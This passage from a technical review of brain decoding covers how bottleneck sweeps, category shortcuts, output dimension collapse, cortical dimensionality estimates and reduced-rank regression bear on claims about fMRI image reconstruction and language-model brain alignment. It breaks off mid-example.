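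They propose that every study of this kind report a floor, a ceiling where one exists, and the whole curve of performance against bottleneck size. If a study reports only one of these, they want it to be the floor, which most earlier work left out. This is good advice however one interprets the bottleneck. With a floor and a ceiling, readers can tell whether an improvement comes from the new decoder or from its generator, and with the whole curve they can apply their own tolerance.

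Mayo and colleagues also say that decoders should ideally need large bottlenecks to reach nearly full performance, because this would show that they rely on the neural signal. This target is harder to defend than their proposals. They warn against chasing image quality by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, but the law applies equally to bottleneck size. Poor training can inflate bottleneck size, and in the example with 14,000 voxels the best possible decoder needs only one dimension. Bottleneck size is more informative alongside the distance from the ceiling, because a decoder that improves its score on the same scans with the same generator must be getting something more from the brain, whether or not it needs a larger bottleneck.

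## Image decoders that guess the category

A small bottleneck limits how many numbers a decoder receives, but it doesn't determine what those numbers represent. They could describe a scene's layout and contents in a way that would work for any photograph, or do little more than pick one of a few dozen familiar categories, which the generator then turns into a typical picture.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, looked for this shortcut in both image decoders that Mayo and colleagues later tested in a bottleneck sweep. They changed the test images, the brain data and the training set rather than using a bottleneck. For comparison, they ran iCNN, an older decoder that adjusts an image until its features in an object-recognition network match the features predicted from the scan. They conclude that the realistic pictures from the newer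 decoders are largely a combination of classification and invention.

### Test images that resemble the training images

Both decoders were trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of its captions with UMAP, which places high-dimensional points on a plane and keeps neighbours together where possible. The plot showed about 40 clusters, each described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test photographs fell into the same clusters. The training photographs closest to a test photograph, as measured by DreamSim, shared its layout as well as its subject. A decoder that identified only the cluster could therefore return something close to the right picture.

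The number 40 is approximate because Shirakawa and colleagues chose it by eye. UMAP can also exaggerate the gaps between groups, although a similar pattern appeared with different settings.

The Deeprecon dataset avoids the overlap. Its training set has 1,200 natural photographs, and its test set has photographs from other categories as well as simple artificial shapes. Both newer decoders still produced realistic pictures on this dataset, but the pictures resembled what the person had seen much less. Even when the person had seen a plain geometric shape, these decoders produced a realistic image. iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets.

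The two datasets differ in size as well as categories. Deeprecon has about 8,000 recordings per person, while the other has 30,000. Shirakawa and colleagues also used only one person from each dataset and compared the pictures by eye. iCNN's success shows that the Deeprecon scans contain enough information for a recognisable picture, but the other two decoders may have failed partly for reasons other than unfamiliar categories.

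The *NSD-Imagery* benchmark offers a closer comparison, because it takes decoders trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset and tests them on new scans of the same participants. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of research on decoding imagined pictures, also compiles the benchmark's results for seen images. Human raters had to distinguish the reconstruction of the right image from a reconstruction of another image, and chance was 50%.

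| Decoder | Complex scenes | Simple shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 88% | 72% |
| iCNN | 73% | 76% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 50% | 49% |

Brain-Diffuser loses much of its advantage on shapes but stays well above chance, so it retains some use outside its training categories. However, the benchmark has only six shapes, and a decoder could also get this result by choosing the trained category with the most similar outline.

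### Plausible pictures from shuffled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and displayed the one most similar to the target according to image-recognition networks. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this selection with scans that carried no information about the photographs, which they made by shuffling each voxel's values across the test photographs, independently of the other voxels. They first used the shuffled scans to predict only the rough picture, then to predict the caption features as well. Both times, the best of the five pictures could look convincing next to the target.

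They report this with examples and not scores, so it isn't clear how often it happened. But choosing one of five pictures with the target in view can add up to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, of information that didn't come from the brain. If each picture fell independently into one of 40 equally likely categories, a single picture would match the target's category 2.5% of the time, and at least one of five would match 12% of the time. With 982 test photographs, that would give more than a hundred matches to pick examples from. Pictures generated from the same shuffled scan would resemble each other more than this assumes, so the real gain may be smaller.

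Ozcelik and VanRullen didn't select Brain-Diffuser's pictures this way, and Takagi and Nishimoto later switched to showing randomly chosen ones. The result is therefore a reason not to judge these decoders from a gallery of examples, but it doesn't show that their unselected pictures don't depend on the scan.

### What the predicted features identify

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the features that Brain-Diffuser predicts from a scan, without using the generator. They compared the predicted CLIP features with the true features of the correct photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. The correct photograph was the closest match in nearly 0% of cases. The features that iCNN predicts from the middle layers of its network did moderately well on the same test.

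This test is demanding because picking out one of 8,860 candidates takes about 13.1 bits, and many of the candidates look alike. A decoder that could identify only which of 40 equal clusters the photograph was in would have to guess among about 221 photographs, and would be right 0.45% of the time. Guessing the category would produce a score near zero, but a decoder that narrowed the candidates to 50 would still score only 2%, so the result is stronger evidence against precise identification than against the decoder recovering any detail beyond the category.

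Leaving out whole categories gives more direct evidence. Shirakawa and colleagues divided the photographs into 40 clusters, removed one cluster from the training set, and predicted features for the test photographs in that cluster. They checked which cluster's average features were closest to each prediction. As a control, they trained on the same number of photographs without excluding the cluster. Accuracy for every cluster was much lower when the decoder had not trained on that cluster, and was often 0%. Random guessing would score 2.5%, so a score of zero means that the errors were systematic, with predictions falling closest to clusters the decoder had trained on.

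A common measure in this field, pairwise identification, largely missed the failure. It asks whether a prediction is closer to the correct image than to one other test image, and it often stayed above chance for the excluded clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues explain how a decoder can score well on it without any detail. Suppose the test set has $k$ equally common categories, and the decoder can't tell images in the same category apart but wins against an image from another category with probability $q$. Its expected accuracy is

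$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) q$$

With two categories and $q = 1$, this is 75%. With 40 categories it is 98.75%, so a decoder that identifies only the category would look almost perfect.

### Output dimension collapse

The drift towards familiar clusters has a mathematical explanation. Let the rows of $X$ be the $n$ training scans and the rows of $Y$ the features of the corresponding images. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, has the solution

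$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

For a new scan $x$, the predicted features are

$$\hat y = W^\top x = Y^\top m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, y_i, \qquad m = X (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th training image. The new scan affects only the weights $m_i$. Whatever the person is looking at, the prediction is a weighted sum of these feature vectors, so it always lies in their span, the set of all such sums. Shirakawa and colleagues call this restriction output dimension collapse.

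For example, suppose a feature space has three dimensions, with all skiing photographs at $(1,0,0)$ and all giraffe photographs at $(0,1,0)$. A regression trained on these two categories always predicts something of the form $(a,b,0)$. If airplane photographs are at $(0,0,1)$, the regression cannot predict their features from any scan, however clean.

The span alone is a loose limit for Brain-Diffuser. Each of its three regressions predicts at least 59,136 features from 8,859 examples, so each set of predictions can vary along at most 8,859 dimensions. That is far more than 50. Zhang, Liang and Zhou point out that the tighter limit comes from clustering. One can see this by writing each training target as the centre of its cluster, $\mu_c$, plus a deviation $\varepsilon_i$:

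$$\hat y = \sum_{c} M_c\, \mu_c + \sum_{i} m_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

where $M_c$ is the sum of the weights on the images in cluster $c$. If the images in a cluster are alike, or the scans don't predict their differences well, the right-hand sum is small. The prediction is then close to a blend of cluster centres, and with 40 clusters only 40 numbers are needed to specify the blend.

A prediction confined to the span of the training targets can still be correct for a target outside the training set. If the training targets are $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$, adding the last two, subtracting the first and halving the result gives $(0,0,1)$, which is not one of them. For this to work, the training images must vary in enough independent ways. Shirakawa and colleagues simulated this with 500,000 training examples spread over different numbers of clusters. The regression never identified a new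 cluster when there were few in training, but with enough of them it identified new clusters as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training images didn't have to fill the whole space.

Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) showed in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* that too few examples can cause the same problem even without clusters. They took the true features of a test image and found the closest point in the span of the training targets. No regression of this kind can get closer, so the remaining distance is an unavoidable error, which can be computed without brain data. With Deeprecon's 1,200 training images and about a million features, the unavoidable part made up 70% of the squared error for natural images and 40% for artificial shapes. The error stayed large even when training and test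 categories overlapped.

Otsuka and colleagues also analysed a way out. A sparse decoder selects a different set of voxels for each feature, so the weights on the training images differ from feature to feature:

$$\hat y_k = \sum_{i} m_i^{(k)}\, y_{ik}$$

If one feature happens to equal the sum of two others in every training image, ordinary ridge regression will preserve that relation in every prediction. A sparse decoder that predicts each of the three features from its own set of voxels can break the relation, but it still can't learn to predict a feature that never varied in training.

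Sparsity helps only if each feature depends on few voxels and the selection finds most of them. In Otsuka and colleagues' analysis, choosing voxels at random doesn't reduce the error. On the real Deeprecon scans, a sparse decoder had only a slightly lower error than an ordinary one, which they attribute to noise. It had no advantage with CLIP features, so sparsity is unlikely to help decoders like Brain-Diffuser, which depend on CLIP.

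A linear bottleneck would remove the sparse decoder's advantage. If a linear map computes all features from the same $L$ numbers, all predictions lie in the same space of at most $L$ dimensions. Lowering $L$ would therefore limit both how varied the sparse decoder's output can be and how much of the scan it can use, and either could cause a drop in the curve.

### A category takes about five bits

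Naming one of 40 equally likely categories takes $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, and less if some categories are more common. The category alone can therefore supply more than half of the roughly 10 bits needed to pick out one of the 982 test photographs. A strong generative prior can then produce a convincing giraffe or ski slope from the category, and the layout may also be roughly right because the test photographs resemble the training ones.

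In principle, a bottleneck of size 1 could carry the category as a number with 40 levels. A linear map couldn't turn those levels into 40 unrelated feature vectors, so a linear bottleneck needs more dimensions. Forty cluster centres span at most 39 dimensions around their average, so 39 numbers are enough to reproduce any of them exactly. Fewer are enough if some centres are nearly blends of others.

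Mayo and colleagues recovered most of Brain-Diffuser's performance with a bottleneck size of 50, which is therefore large enough for a pure category guess, though this doesn't establish that the decoder makes one. Their probes also recovered brightness, contrast and edge strength from small bottlenecks. This suggests that more than the category gets through, but these properties also vary with category. Ski slopes, for example, are bright and mostly white. A probe would have to predict these properties better than each category's average does to show that the bottleneck carries information about them beyond the category.

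A bottleneck sweep can't show whether a decoder is only guessing the category, because a shortcut and a genuine code can produce the same curve. One decoder might name one of 40 categories, while another measures 39 visual properties that could describe any scene. Both fit through 39 dimensions, and both could score equally well on test photographs that resemble the training set. Subtracting the floor wouldn't distinguish them either. Random input carries no information about the category, so the full gain from guessing it correctly would remain after the subtraction.

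Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, frame the problem by how many outcomes a system can reach. A detailed and apparently correct picture impresses people because so many other pictures were possible. If there were $N$ possibilities, the match seems to be worth $\log_2 N$ bits of evidence. But if the system would produce an equally convincing picture once in $k$ attempts without any information about the target, the match is worth at most $\log_2 k$ bits. In their example, $N$ is a million and $k$ is 50, so a match that seems to be worth about 20 bits is worth at most 5.6. Raising the picture's resolution increases $N$ but does not change $k$. Both authors also worked on the original study, so this generalises their earlier argument and isn't independent support for it.

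### Controls that can expose the shortcut

An experimenter could repeat the sweep with whole categories left out of the training set. A decoder that only chooses among trained categories should fail on the missing ones at every bottleneck size, while a code that describes scenes in general should still work. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because output dimension collapse can prevent a regression from predicting a new category even when the scan contains the information.

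Decoders can pass this kind of test. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) describes an early decoder by Miyawaki and colleagues that learned from 440 random patterns on a 10 by 10 grid of squares. It predicted the contrast of small patches separately, combined the predictions, and reconstructed letters and geometric shapes that weren't in the training set. Since the grid allows $2^{100}$ patterns, choosing from a list of familiar categories can't explain the result. The decoder's pictures were much less realistic than Brain-Diffuser's but depended far more clearly on the scan.

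Permuting a decoder's inputs, so that scans are paired with the wrong pictures, shows how much of its score depends on having the right scan. *AVID* (2026), a dataset for decoding pictures that people imagine in response to sounds, applies this control to the image decoder MindEye1. The control reassigns each person's scans to the wrong pictures 50 times and keeps the trained decoder fixed. It leaves each scan intact, unlike the voxel-by-voxel shuffle that Shirakawa and colleagues used.

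Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* for a decoder that reconstructs images from EEG. They gave the generator features predicted for the wrong pictures and, in a separate run, the true features. The last column below shows where the real decoder's score falls between the mismatched score and the true-feature score.

| Measure | Mismatched features | Real decoder | True features | Share of the gap |
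|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 21% |
| SSIM | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 19% |
| CLIP identification | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 67% |

The decoder would get most of its SSIM of 0.45 with the wrong brain data. Li and colleagues compare the 0.45 with the published scores of four earlier decoders, which range from 0.34 to 0.37. Their decoder would beat all four even with the wrong data, although the four used different generators and settings. The EEG contributes much more clearly to CLIP identification, but this is a pairwise measure, and a decoder can do well on it by getting the category right.

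To separate category from detail, Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose two kinds of mismatch. One uses a scan from any other picture, and the other uses a scan from a different picture in the same category. They define neural dependence as the drop in score when the mismatched scan replaces the right one:

$$\Lambda = \text{score with the right scan} - \text{score with a mismatched scan}$$

Suppose a decoder scores 0.80 with the right scan, 0.45 with a scan from any other picture and 0.75 with one from another picture in the same category. The total drop is 0.35, but only 0.05 of it depends on which picture in the category the person saw. Researchers could measure both the total drop and the drop within the category at every bottleneck size, which would show whether a larger bottleneck adds detail or only makes decoding the category more reliable. Zhang, Liang and Zhou have not validated the measure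 on independent data, and they warn that even a drop within a category doesn't prove that all the visible detail came from the brain.

The control also has to repeat any selection of results. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the entire analysis on mismatched data. If a researcher shows the best of five pictures from real scans, the fair comparison is the best of five from mismatched scans.

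**Recovery from true features.** Like Mayo and colleagues, who were measuring the ceiling, Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the true features, but they judged the resulting pictures by eye. Both newer decoders produced images with the right kind of content but a visibly different appearance, while iCNN's images closely resembled the originals. Within Brain-Diffuser, the features for the rough picture were enough to recover the original closely, and the CLIP features caused the deviations. Details that a generator invents even with perfect input can't be evidence of what the scan contained. The test doesn't show whether the predicted features carry more than a category, so it complements the other two controls.

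These controls are still uncommon in research on imagined pictures. Of ten studies that Zhang, Liang and Zhou checked, one fully reported a control with uninformative brain data and five partly did. None reported recovery from true features or an analysis of how the training and test images overlapped.

All of the controls also depend on a suitable score. *Phantom Evidence* describes a case from *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), a reanalysis by the same group of a method for reconstructing imagined pictures. Images built only from decoded CLIP features looked unlike their targets, yet pairwise identification was about 75% in CLIP's own feature space and close to chance by pixel correlation. Brain-Diffuser also builds its pictures from predicted CLIP features, so the 95% of CLIP similarity retained at a bottleneck size of 50 may partly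 measure how well the generator's output matches the features it is given. The 75% retained on DreamSim is probably a better guide to how much visible resemblance was preserved.

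## How many dimensions the scanned signal contains

To show that a decoder leaves brain signal unused, a small bottleneck must pass less usable signal than the scan contains. Mayo and colleagues estimate the effective dimension of Brain-Diffuser's scans at 2,257, but their estimate counts noise as well as signal.

Noise should differ from one viewing of a photograph to the next, so one way to exclude it is to keep only the responses that repeat. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, each person saw about 10,000 photographs up to three times each. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) used these repeats and found reliable responses to the photographs spread over thousands of dimensions. A study of neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, defined dimension differently and found about ten.

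### Variance that repeats

Gauthaman and colleagues analysed the voxels that respond to pictures, between 12,000 and 18,000 per person. Let $X$ hold a person's responses to the first viewing of each photograph and $Y$ the responses to the second, with a row for each photograph and a column for each voxel. Seven eighths of the photographs serve as training data, and a singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the two viewings vary together:

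$$\tfrac{1}{n} X_{\text{train}}^\top Y_{\text{train}} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Each column of $U$ or $V$ is a weighted sum of voxels, and the columns run from the strongest shared variation to the weakest. The values in $\Sigma$ can't be negative, so even pure noise would seem to have some shared variance along every direction. Gauthaman and colleagues therefore discard these values and measure the covariance again on the remaining eighth of the photographs:

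$$\hat\sigma_k = \mathrm{cov}(X_{\text{test}}\, u_k,\; Y_{\text{test}}\, v_k)$$

If nothing along dimension $k$ both repeats between viewings and carries over to new photographs, the expected value is zero, and individual estimates can be negative. Each eighth of the data is held out in turn, and the results are averaged. Neighbouring dimensions are also averaged in bins that widen with rank, because the weakest dimensions are too noisy to detect one at a time.

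Gauthaman and colleagues used a permutation test to measure how large these values can get by chance. They shuffled the held-out responses to the second viewing, so that each was paired with the wrong photograph, and recomputed the whole spectrum. Over 5,000 shuffles, the shuffled values averaged zero, as expected. The real values were about ten times larger than the upper range of the shuffled ones, across ranks spanning several orders of magnitude.

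The reliable variance of dimension $k$ fell roughly as $k^{-1.6}$ over nearly four orders of magnitude. This power law has no natural cut-off between signal dimensions and the rest. Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that visual cortex has no well-defined number of dimensions, and that any estimate mostly reflects the size of the dataset. More photographs made the high-ranking dimensions more reliable.

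The last bins average over thousands of the weakest dimensions, so a bin can have a positive average even if many of its dimensions carry no signal. Gauthaman and colleagues also accept that other long-tailed distributions might fit as well as a power law. A frontal region that pictures barely activate had a spectrum of similar shape, about ten times weaker, so the shape alone is weak evidence about visual detail.

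Comparing different people gives better evidence that the signal concerns the pictures. Gauthaman and colleagues used the 766 photographs that all eight participants saw at least twice, and replaced the second viewing with another person's responses. The variance fell as about $k^{-1.5}$ over slightly more than two orders of magnitude, the most that 766 photographs allow. Most of the reliable variance within one person was shared with others, although the part specific to that person grew with rank.

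This sharing appears only after rotating one person's activity patterns to match another's. When Gauthaman and colleagues aligned the brains by anatomy alone, they detected only about ten shared dimensions. They also found the power law in a second fMRI dataset and in electrical recordings from monkeys, so it isn't specific to one dataset or to fMRI.

### Why the curve could still flatten at 50

If variance falls exactly as $k^{-1.6}$ over 10,000 dimensions, the share held by the first 50 is

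$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{50} k^{-1.6}}{\sum_{k=1}^{10{,}000} k^{-1.6}} \approx \frac{2.13}{2.28} \approx 93\%$$

Suppose a decoder uses all 10,000 dimensions, and its score rises in proportion to the signal variance it receives. A bottleneck that keeps the strongest 50 dimensions would preserve 93% of the score. The saturation size would be 26 at a 10% tolerance and 80 at a 5% tolerance. A flat curve beyond 50 therefore doesn't show whether a decoder ignores the other 9,950 dimensions or uses them for a small gain.

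These figures are illustrative, because they depend heavily on the exponent, which depends on the estimator. Gauthaman and colleagues got different slopes from the same scans using ordinary PCA, a version that checks only for repetition, and their own method, which also requires the result to carry over to new photographs. They warn against comparing exponents across methods. Their stricter method probably loses more signal at high ranks, where the directions are hardest to learn, so the true spectrum could be flatter than $k^{-1.6}$.

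| Exponent | Share of variance in the first 50 of 10,000 dimensions | Dimensions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 46% | about 6,100 |
| 1.2 | 69% | about 2,700 |
| 1.5 | 90% | about 180 |
| 1.6 | 93% | 80 |

Mayo and colleagues also used the 95% criterion to get their figure of 2,257. If the criterion were applied to the reliable variance alone, with an exponent of 1.6, it would give an effective dimension of 80. That is still more than the 16 they found for the bottleneck of size 50, but the gap is much smaller.

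None of the image scores that Mayo and colleagues used weights brain dimensions by variance directly. DreamSim, for instance, compares finished pictures, and the trained bottleneck is free to choose a weak dimension that helps to predict them. But the regressions in these decoders tend to favour strong dimensions anyway. Ridge regression multiplies the contribution of a direction with variance $v$ in the training scans by

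$$\frac{v}{v + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, scaled to match $v$. A direction with a hundred times the variance of the penalty keeps 99% of its contribution, and one with a hundredth keeps 1%. The original decoder may therefore have neglected most of the tail before anyone added a bottleneck.

Gauthaman and colleagues show that a variance-weighted score can be insensitive to dimensions that two brains share. They compared two people using representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pictures that evoke similar activity in one brain also do so in the other. The score barely changed when they reduced one person's data to its first ten principal components, even though their own method found shared signal well beyond ten dimensions.

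Variance also understates how much information the weak dimensions can hold. Suppose the signal and noise are Gaussian, the noise is independent and equally strong in every dimension, and the signal variance in dimension $k$ is $100\,k^{-1.6}$ times the noise variance. The total information is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10{,}000} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + 100\,k^{-1.6}\right) \approx 40 \text{ bits}$$

The first 50 dimensions hold 93% of the signal variance but supply only about 30 of these bits, or 74%. The remaining 11 or so bits would in principle be enough to identify one of Brain-Diffuser's 982 test photographs. If the scans were much noisier, the two percentages would converge, because information is nearly proportional to signal variance when the signal is weak.

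### The case for about ten dimensions

Much of the argument about high- and low-dimensional codes concerns mice. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the animals viewed about 2,800 images, and reported that the variance of the $k$th principal component of the responses falls as $1/k$. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found in simulations that the method used to get this result makes the variance appear to fall more slowly than it does. The method estimates its directions from noisy data, so they may not be the directions in which the signal varies most.

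Pospisil and Pillow estimate the average of the signal variances, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, without estimating the directions. They then fit a spectrum to these averages. For the mouse data, this spectrum falls slowly at first and then about 20% more steeply than $1/k$, which makes the code lower-dimensional than Stringer and colleagues had thought. Pospisil and Pillow describe ten dimensions as dominant, but these account for only about 30% of the variance.

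Abdelaleem, Wood and colleagues pose a larger challenge in *A Nonlinear Information-Theoretic Approach Reveals the Low Dimensionality of Visual Neural Codes*, a 2026 conference abstract. They split a population of at least 10,000 V1 neurons into random halves and estimated the mutual information between them. Neural networks compressed each half's activity to $d$ numbers, and the estimate stopped rising once $d$ reached about 10. The linear variance spectrum declined only gradually, so they argue that V1 looks high-dimensional because researchers have analysed it with linear methods.

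The argument has a sound geometric basis, since neural activity can occupy more linear dimensions than are needed to describe it. The tip of a clock's hour hand, for example, moves in two dimensions, but one number is enough to give its position. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, distinguishes the embedding dimension, which is the number of linear directions the activity occupies, from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activity lies. In rats, the activity of hundreds of grid cells, which help the animal track its position, occupied about six linear dimensions but lay on a two-dimensional, doughnut-shaped surface. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) likewise treats the number of linear dimensions found in mouse V1 as only an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension.

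Gauthaman and colleagues also acknowledge that a nonlinear method might describe their scans with fewer dimensions, so the two results don't contradict each other. The definition of dimension is also not the only difference between them.

| | Human scans | V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | fMRI of 12,000 to 18,000 voxels across visual cortex | at least 10,000 neurons in one area |
| What counts as signal | whatever recurs when the person sees the photograph again | whatever the two halves of the population share |
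| Meaning of "dimension" | a linear direction | one number in a nonlinear summary |
| Result | no limit found up to nearly 10,000 | about 10 |

Abdelaleem and colleagues don't name the species or the stimuli, although the population size matches the mouse recordings. Species may matter less than expected, since *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques too, but from only 166 neurons and with the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticise. The area covered probably matters more, because the fMRI scans span several visual areas that respond to different things, even though each voxel pools the activity of many neurons.

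The two definitions of signal also exclude different things. If only one neuron represents some feature and responds to it reliably, splitting the population in half hides this response, because only one half contains that neuron. Comparing two viewings would reveal it. But two halves recorded at the same moment share changes in alertness or movement that are unrelated to the picture. These changes could add to the count of ten, and comparing separate viewings would mostly remove them.

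Weak dimensions are especially hard to detect from the point where an information curve flattens. In the 40-bit example, the last 9,950 dimensions hold about 0.001 bits each on average. Adding any one of them would not raise the curve visibly above its error bars, although together they hold a quarter of the information. Gauthaman and colleagues found their tail by averaging over thousands of dimensions. In tests on artificial data, Gulati and colleagues' information-based estimate of dimension became inaccurate when each dimension carried too little information or there were too few samples.

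The estimator can also limit the result. NeuralMI, Abdelaleem's software for such measurements, offers one estimator whose estimates can never exceed the logarithm of the number of samples in a training batch, or 7 bits for a batch of 128. Its documentation recommends a different estimator for counting dimensions, because this cap could flatten the curve before the width of the summary becomes the limit.

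### What would count as unused signal

If the power law describes usable signal, a bottleneck of size 50 leaves out thousands of dimensions that respond reliably to pictures. That would support Mayo and colleagues' claim that the scans contain more than the bottleneck passes, but it wouldn't establish their claim that the original decoder ignored the rest.

If the human scans turned out to have an intrinsic dimension of about ten, a decoder that saturates at a bottleneck size of 50 might still receive nearly all the information in them. By a theorem of Hassler Whitney, almost any linear map to $2d + 1$ numbers, or 21 for $d = 10$, keeps all the points on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface distinct. Noise would blur points that end up close together, though, and the rest of the decoder would have to straighten out the curved surface, which a linear second stage couldn't do.

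Reliable signal may also be useless for reconstructing pictures. In *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information*, Han and Bonner (2026) tested whether low-variance dimensions relate to what people perceive. They applied PCA to responses from the middle of the visual pathway in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and selected groups of pictures that evoked extreme values on particular dimensions. Eighty people judged whether such a group or a random group was more similar to a reference picture. Dimensions 10 to 100 predicted these judgements as well as dimensions 1 to 10, even though those beyond the tenth had no obvious meaning. In a second experiment, 74 people judged which of two groups looked more coherent, and the dimensions with a significant effect were scattered across the whole range tested.

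This suggests that the weaker dimensions may be relevant to vision, but the judgements concern groups of pictures. A decoder has to work from the scan of a single photograph, where a weak dimension may be mostly noise.

The quantity at issue is the information about the picture that remains in the scan once the bottleneck's output is known. Since the bottleneck's output $Z$ is computed from the scan $X$, the information about the picture $Y$ divides exactly into two parts:

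$$I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The last term is the signal that the bottleneck leaves out. Researchers could look for it by training one model to identify held-out photographs from the bottleneck's 50 numbers, and another to identify them from those numbers plus the full scan. The candidates should include many photographs from the same category, so that recognising the category isn't enough. Testing the rest of the scan by itself could miss signal, because some voxels help only by cancelling noise in others.

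The original decoder would need the same test. If it identified photographs no better than was possible with the 50 numbers, while another model did better with the same scans, it would be failing to use some of the usable signal. If no model improved on the 50 numbers, the result would be less clear, since 8,859 training photographs may be too few for a model to learn to use thousands of weak dimensions.

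Researchers could address the dispute over dimension by applying the nonlinear information estimate to two viewings of the same photographs in the human scans. This would hold the species, recording method and definition of signal constant. Gulati and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions depends on which two things one compares. For a decoder, the most relevant pair is the scan and the picture, because that comparison counts only the dimensions that help predict what the person saw.

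## Language-model features that predict brain activity

The size of bottleneck a system needs depends on its output as well as its input. A short formula describes this dependence when the map between them is linear and the score is squared error. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used a language model's representation of each word to predict the brain activity of people hearing it, and varied the size of the bottleneck. These representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a few tens of dimensions predicted brain activity as well as the full representation did.

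When a language model's features predict brain activity accurately, some researchers treat this as a sign that brains and language models represent language in similar ways. It therefore matters how much of the model's representation the prediction depends on.

### Three datasets and six models

All the recordings come from people listening to natural speech. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) describes the first dataset, in which nine people with a total of 1,330 electrodes on the brain's surface listened to a 30-minute podcast. In the second, three people with electrodes inside the brain watched the film *Cars 2*. The third contains fMRI scans of eight people listening to stories over five sessions.

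The inputs came from four models trained to predict the next word (GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3), one trained to fill in missing words (RoBERTa), and a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Paris and Finn took five layers from each model, ranging from the first to the last. They kept every electrode or voxel that at least one layer of one model predicted better than chance. This lenient filter kept 1,200 of the 1,330 podcast electrodes.

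### Reduced-rank regression

Let each row of $X$ hold a model's representation of one word, and the same row of $Y$ the brain's response to it, with every column centred on zero. A linear bottleneck of size $L$ turns the representation into $L$ numbers and then turns those into a prediction for every electrode. The combined weights $W$ are a product of two matrices that meet in $L$ dimensions. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, point out that such products are exactly the matrices of rank $L$ or less, where rank is the number of independent directions a linear map can carry. The best bottleneck therefore solves

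$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(W)\le L} \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2$$

where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of all squared entries. This is reduced-rank regression, and it has an exact solution. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, derive it by first fitting the map without a bottleneck:

$$\hat W = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad \hat Y = X\hat W$$

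The errors of this fit, $Y - \hat Y$, are uncorrelated with every column of $X$, and so with anything a linear map can compute from $X$. The squared error of any other linear map then splits into two parts:

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 = \lVert Y - \hat Y \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat Y - XW \rVert^2$$

The bottleneck has no effect on the first part. All that remains is to approximate the fitted outputs $\hat Y$ as closely as possible with rank $L$. The singular value decomposition does this by writing them as a sum of patterns, from the strongest to the weakest:

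$$\hat Y = \sum_j d_j\, u_j v_j^\top, \qquad d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $v_j$ is a pattern of activity across the electrodes, $u_j$ gives its relative strength for each word, and $d_j^2$ is its total squared size. The closest approximation of rank $L$ keeps the first $L$ patterns. If $V_L$ has $v_1$ to $v_L$ as its columns, the solution is

$$W_L = \hat W V_L V_L^\top$$

The bottleneck passes on the $L$ numbers $V_L^\top \hat W^\top x$, and $V_L$ expands them into a prediction for every electrode.

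Decomposing the weights $\hat W$ instead of the fitted outputs would give a different and usually worse answer. In Wu and Pillow's example, one input direction has twice the weight of another but a ninth of its variance. A direction's contribution to the output is its squared weight times its variance, so the direction with the smaller weight contributes more, by 9 to 4.

Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, show that the error at size $L$ is the full fit's error plus the squared singular values that the bottleneck drops. Let $E_L$ be the error at size $L$, $E_{\text{full}}$ the error without a bottleneck, and $E_0$ the error from predicting the average response to every word, which serves as the floor. Then

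$$\frac{E_0 - E_L}{E_0 - E_{\text{full}}} = \frac{\sum_{j \le L} d_j^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

The left side is the floor-adjusted score. The bottleneck curve is therefore a running total of the squared singular values of the fitted outputs.

Suppose a representation contains four uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and a researcher uses it to predict two recordings with four electrodes each. In recording A, two electrodes respond to the first feature with a weight of 3, the third responds to the second feature with a weight of 1, and the fourth responds to the third feature with a weight of 1. In recording B, each electrode responds to a different feature with a weight of $\sqrt 5$. The total predictable variance is 20 in both recordings.

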